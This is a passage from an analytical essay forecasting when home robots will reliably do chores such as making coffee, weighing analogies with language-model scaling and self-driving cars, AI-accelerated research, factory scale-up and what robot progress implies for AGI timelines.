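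The Tesla figure is rough because it relies on surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the software only where they trust it. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. But the gap between two years and ten is much larger than these errors are likely to explain, so a forecast depends heavily on whether home robots improve more like Tesla's cars or like programs that write code.

### The analogy with language models

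Language models became much more general when companies trained larger networks on more text, without designing a separate system for each task. Robot companies now train similar networks on large datasets. If the analogy holds, larger networks and more data will make robots general too. This will produce a dependable home robot only if performance keeps improving with data, enough useful data is available, and robots become more reliable as they become more general.

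There is good evidence that data helps. In the last decade, fine-tuning a pre-trained language model became better than training a new one for each task. Rivière and Denain see early signs of the same change in robotics. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, in which a fine-tuned general model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly every task.

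Researchers at NVIDIA found that each time they multiplied the amount of human video by the same factor, their model's prediction error fell by about the same amount. This pattern fit the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), and robots' average scores on manipulation tasks rose too. The error can't keep falling by equal amounts, though, because it would eventually drop below zero. We also can't tell from a smaller prediction error how often the robot will drop a cup.

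In a talk, the roboticist Mahi Shafiullah compared the sizes of datasets by converting text into the hours a person would need to read it. GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote fluent but often nonsensical text, was trained on about 475,000 hours. Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on 790 million. A large public robot dataset had 4,000 hours. At its reported rate of 50,400 hours of video a day, Index would match GPT-2's total in nine days and Llama 3's in 43 years. If an hour of video is worth an hour of reading, robot companies may already have as much data as early language models did.

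The usefulness of those hours depends partly on how varied they are. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, sends human cleaners wearing sensors into people's homes. According to Hindustan Times, the first three-hour visit is free and later ones start at $10 an hour, so the company apparently values a recording of a new home more than another recording of a familiar one.

The analogy gives good reason to expect robots that attempt many chores, but it is least convincing as a reason to expect robots that hardly ever fail. A chatbot that makes mistakes can still be useful because people can read its answer before acting on it, whereas a robot pouring water can spill it before anyone can check. Progress measured at a 50% success rate can also look much better than progress measured at 99%. If failures occur at random, a robot that completes four-hour tasks half the time would complete 99% of its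 tasks only if they lasted no more than about three and a half minutes.

### The analogy with self-driving cars

Those who expect a long wait often point to self-driving cars. A car built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns began driving around Europe in 1987, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. Google's cars were on public roads in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of that project, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

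Waymo has since grown quickly. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By the end of October it operated in 15. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week.

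But Waymo's business still has problems. Its cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

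| | Self-driving cars | Home robots |
|---|---|---|
| Early demonstration | 1987 | Several chores by 2026; coffee in an unfamiliar home not yet |
| Reliable public service in a limited area | 2020, in Phoenix | Not yet |
| Service in many places | 15 US cities by October 2026 | Not yet |
| Most people no longer need to drive, or do chores | Not yet | Not yet |

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, counts the wait for self-driving cars from about 1980 and says the end "is not near yet". As quoted by strangecosmos in *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, he means the point at which cars drive themselves on such a scale that people don't need to get a licence. That point is closer to mass use than to a reliable service.

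The forecast from this analogy depends heavily on the starting date. If Figure's 2026 trial corresponds to Google's cars in 2009, 11 years before 2020, reliable home robots would arrive in 2037. If it corresponds to Dickmanns's car in 1987, 33 years before 2020, they would arrive in 2059. Computers and learning methods improved enormously between 1987 and 2009, so the shorter wait is probably more relevant, but there is no clear way to choose.

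The two jobs also differ in difficulty and in how reliable they must be. Rivière and Denain argue that moving around is easier than handling objects, because there are no contact forces to manage and simulations match reality better. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. But driving demands far greater reliability. A robot that failed to fold 1% of towels would be an excellent product, whereas if 1% of Waymo's rides in California failed, there would be about 3,600 failures a week, some of them possibly fatal.

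The computer-vision researcher Corso (2026), in *Beyond the CES hype*, argues that home robots need the approach used for self-driving cars. Waymo opens one city at a time, and a robot company could easily copy this by starting with households that own one of a few common coffee machines. Its customers might get reliable coffee years before any robot could reliably pass the coffee test.

The history of self-driving cars is a good reason not to treat a first success as a sign that a reliable product is close, though it is little help in estimating how many more years that product will take.

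### AI that speeds up robotics research

AI systems might shorten the wait by doing robotics research themselves. They could write control software, build simulations and work out why attempts failed. This would make home robots arrive much sooner only if software is the main obstacle and physical experiments don't take up most of the research time.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that hardware isn't the bottleneck. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. PhAIL's early results support him, since human operators moved every item with the same arm that AI policies often failed with. But better software wouldn't fix everything, because even with people in control, Tau's robots left taps dripping and NEO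 nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

Physical experiments are harder to speed up than programming. Hindustan Times calls the limit "clock time": a simulated robot can practise a movement many times in seconds, but a real arm has to make it each time. If AI speeds up only the rest of the work,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (physical share + (1 − physical share) ÷ speed-up of the rest)

Suppose AI makes everything in development ten times faster except physical experiments. If those experiments take half of the development time, development as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster, and 5.5 years becomes three. If they take a fifth, it becomes 3.6 times faster, and 5.5 years becomes about one and a half.

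Companies can reduce the delay by running many robots at once. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 attempts without a failure. At ten minutes each, that takes one robot 50 hours, but 50 robots can finish in one hour. Some wear tests can be quick too. A hand that closes every two seconds reaches 300,000 cycles in a week, although the test doesn't reproduce several years of steam, dust and dishwater.

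Training in simulation isn't limited by real time, but it has a weakness that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can learn an impressive routine in simulation and then fall over an unexpected kerb. Researchers could add kerbs to the simulation, but someone would still have to find out what else real homes contain.

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, is much more optimistic. He argues that AI is already good enough to combine individual acts of dexterity into complex tasks, provided a robot can perform each act reliably. He expects that in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. The argument about combining acts is plausible, but it assumes reliable dexterity, which robots still lack. Gajewski also has a commercial interest in the answer.

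### How fast factories could build robots

Even an excellent home robot would take time to reach millions of homes. According to Market Business News, companies worldwide install more than 600,000 industrial robots a year, and that number recently rose by 11%. An industry of that size would take 27 years to reach ten million robots a year if it kept growing at 11% a year, or about four years if it doubled annually.

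Rapid growth is physically plausible because, as Binder notes, a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Car makers already build tens of millions of vehicles a year.

Binder also estimates how fast production could grow if robots did all the work. Using US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction. It could grow this fast because it could manufacture its own workers. Growth from today's starting point would be slower, since machine tools would run short and electricity generation would take about four years to double. Even so, he expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI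 growth* repeats the annual doubling estimate, but in an interview with Binder, so it isn't independent support.

Binder's calculation covers only what would happen after AI can do the work. It is a reason to expect a short delay between capable robots and mass production, but not to expect capable robots soon. He says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

The first capable robots might not go to homes either. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. A home robot at the same price that saved one hour of such work a day would take almost three years. Hindustan Times expects robots to start with low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, because they aren't yet durable enough for much else. Both could be right at different times, because fragile robots may suit homes better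 than factories, but factories can afford to pay more for robots once they are durable.

### What slow robots imply for AI in general

Adams and colleagues treated the coffee test as a test of general intelligence. By that standard, AI isn't generally intelligent yet. But failing the test is much weaker evidence about how soon AI could do most desk work.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all desk work by 2030. They think that if this is going to happen, there is a 90% chance that robots would still be failing the coffee test in 2026, and that otherwise the chance is 97%. Seeing robots fail should then lower their estimate only from 50% to

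(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 48%

The evidence would count for more if desk work and housework needed the same abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a reason to doubt that they do. According to the paper, AI abilities are uneven, and the length of task AI can handle is likely to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. More simply, operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job that 1X and Tau employ people to do, so an AI that could do every remote job would be able to replace those operators.

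On this strict definition, today's robots are good evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, but not that it is far away. Most people who define AGI by remote work probably have office jobs in mind, and wouldn't change their view because of a robot operator. If AI took over nearly all office work and robots still couldn't make coffee several years later, that would be strong evidence against Binder's argument.

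Defining AGI to include physical work as well as desk work can only move the date later, because both abilities have to be present. A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that AI can do desk work by 2030, and a 40% chance that robots can also do ordinary housework by then if it can. They would answer 50% to a question about desk work and 20% to a question that includes housework. Two forecasters with identical beliefs could therefore seem to disagree sharply about AGI if they used different definitions.

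Desk work may well be automated first, for practical reasons. It leaves behind text and files to learn from, a person can often check the result before it causes harm, and a company can copy a finished program onto thousands of computers in a day. Moravec's paradox and the difference in improvement rates between software and Tesla's cars also fit this order. But factories automated welding long before computers could write a decent letter, because engineers could arrange the factory around the robot, so the order doesn't hold for all physical work. Varied physical work in places nobody has prepared seems likely to come late.

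### The case for short timelines

Existing robot arms and hands can do many chores when people control them, so the main problem is software, and AI software has been improving quickly. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's challenges within three months, using cameras and simple grippers. Figure's robot succeeded in more than half of its attempts in homes where it had never trained. It had learned largely from human video, which the company can collect in huge amounts.

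If failures halve every six months, robots will reach a 99% success rate on a few chores in mid-2029. That rate of improvement would be fast compared with that of Tesla's cars, but at the slow end of METR's range for software. Help from AI researchers could bring the date forward. Remote operators also let companies sell robots before they reach 99% and learn from the robots' mistakes. Once the robots work well, factories like those that make cars could mass-produce them.

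### The case for long timelines

The 56% figure comes from tasks involving toys, towels and beds. Making coffee adds hot liquid, unfamiliar appliances and tight lids, and companies have little data on the forces involved. The easiest failures will probably disappear first, and each later improvement may require several times as much data.

If home robots improve at Tesla's rate, they won't do even those three chores with 99% reliability until about 2036. A robot carrying hot coffee past children may need 99.9%, which would take until about 2042. It would also have to stay reliable after years of wear.

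The money may run out before general-purpose robots arrive. General Motors took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road even though Cruise had once been worth $30 billion. Brooks predicts that over 15 years "a lot of money will have disappeared" into today's humanoids, according to Deccan Herald. Others, including the roboticist Chris Paxton, disagree. If investors lose patience, companies will collect less data and robots will improve more slowly.

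The arguments for short timelines are more convincing for a first success, which takes only one good run in an easy kitchen, than for independent housework, where rare failures, wear and unfamiliar machines all matter and the arguments for long timelines are stronger. For reliable chores, the choice between short and long timelines depends mostly on the halving time, and a second trial like Figure's would be better evidence than any of these analogies.
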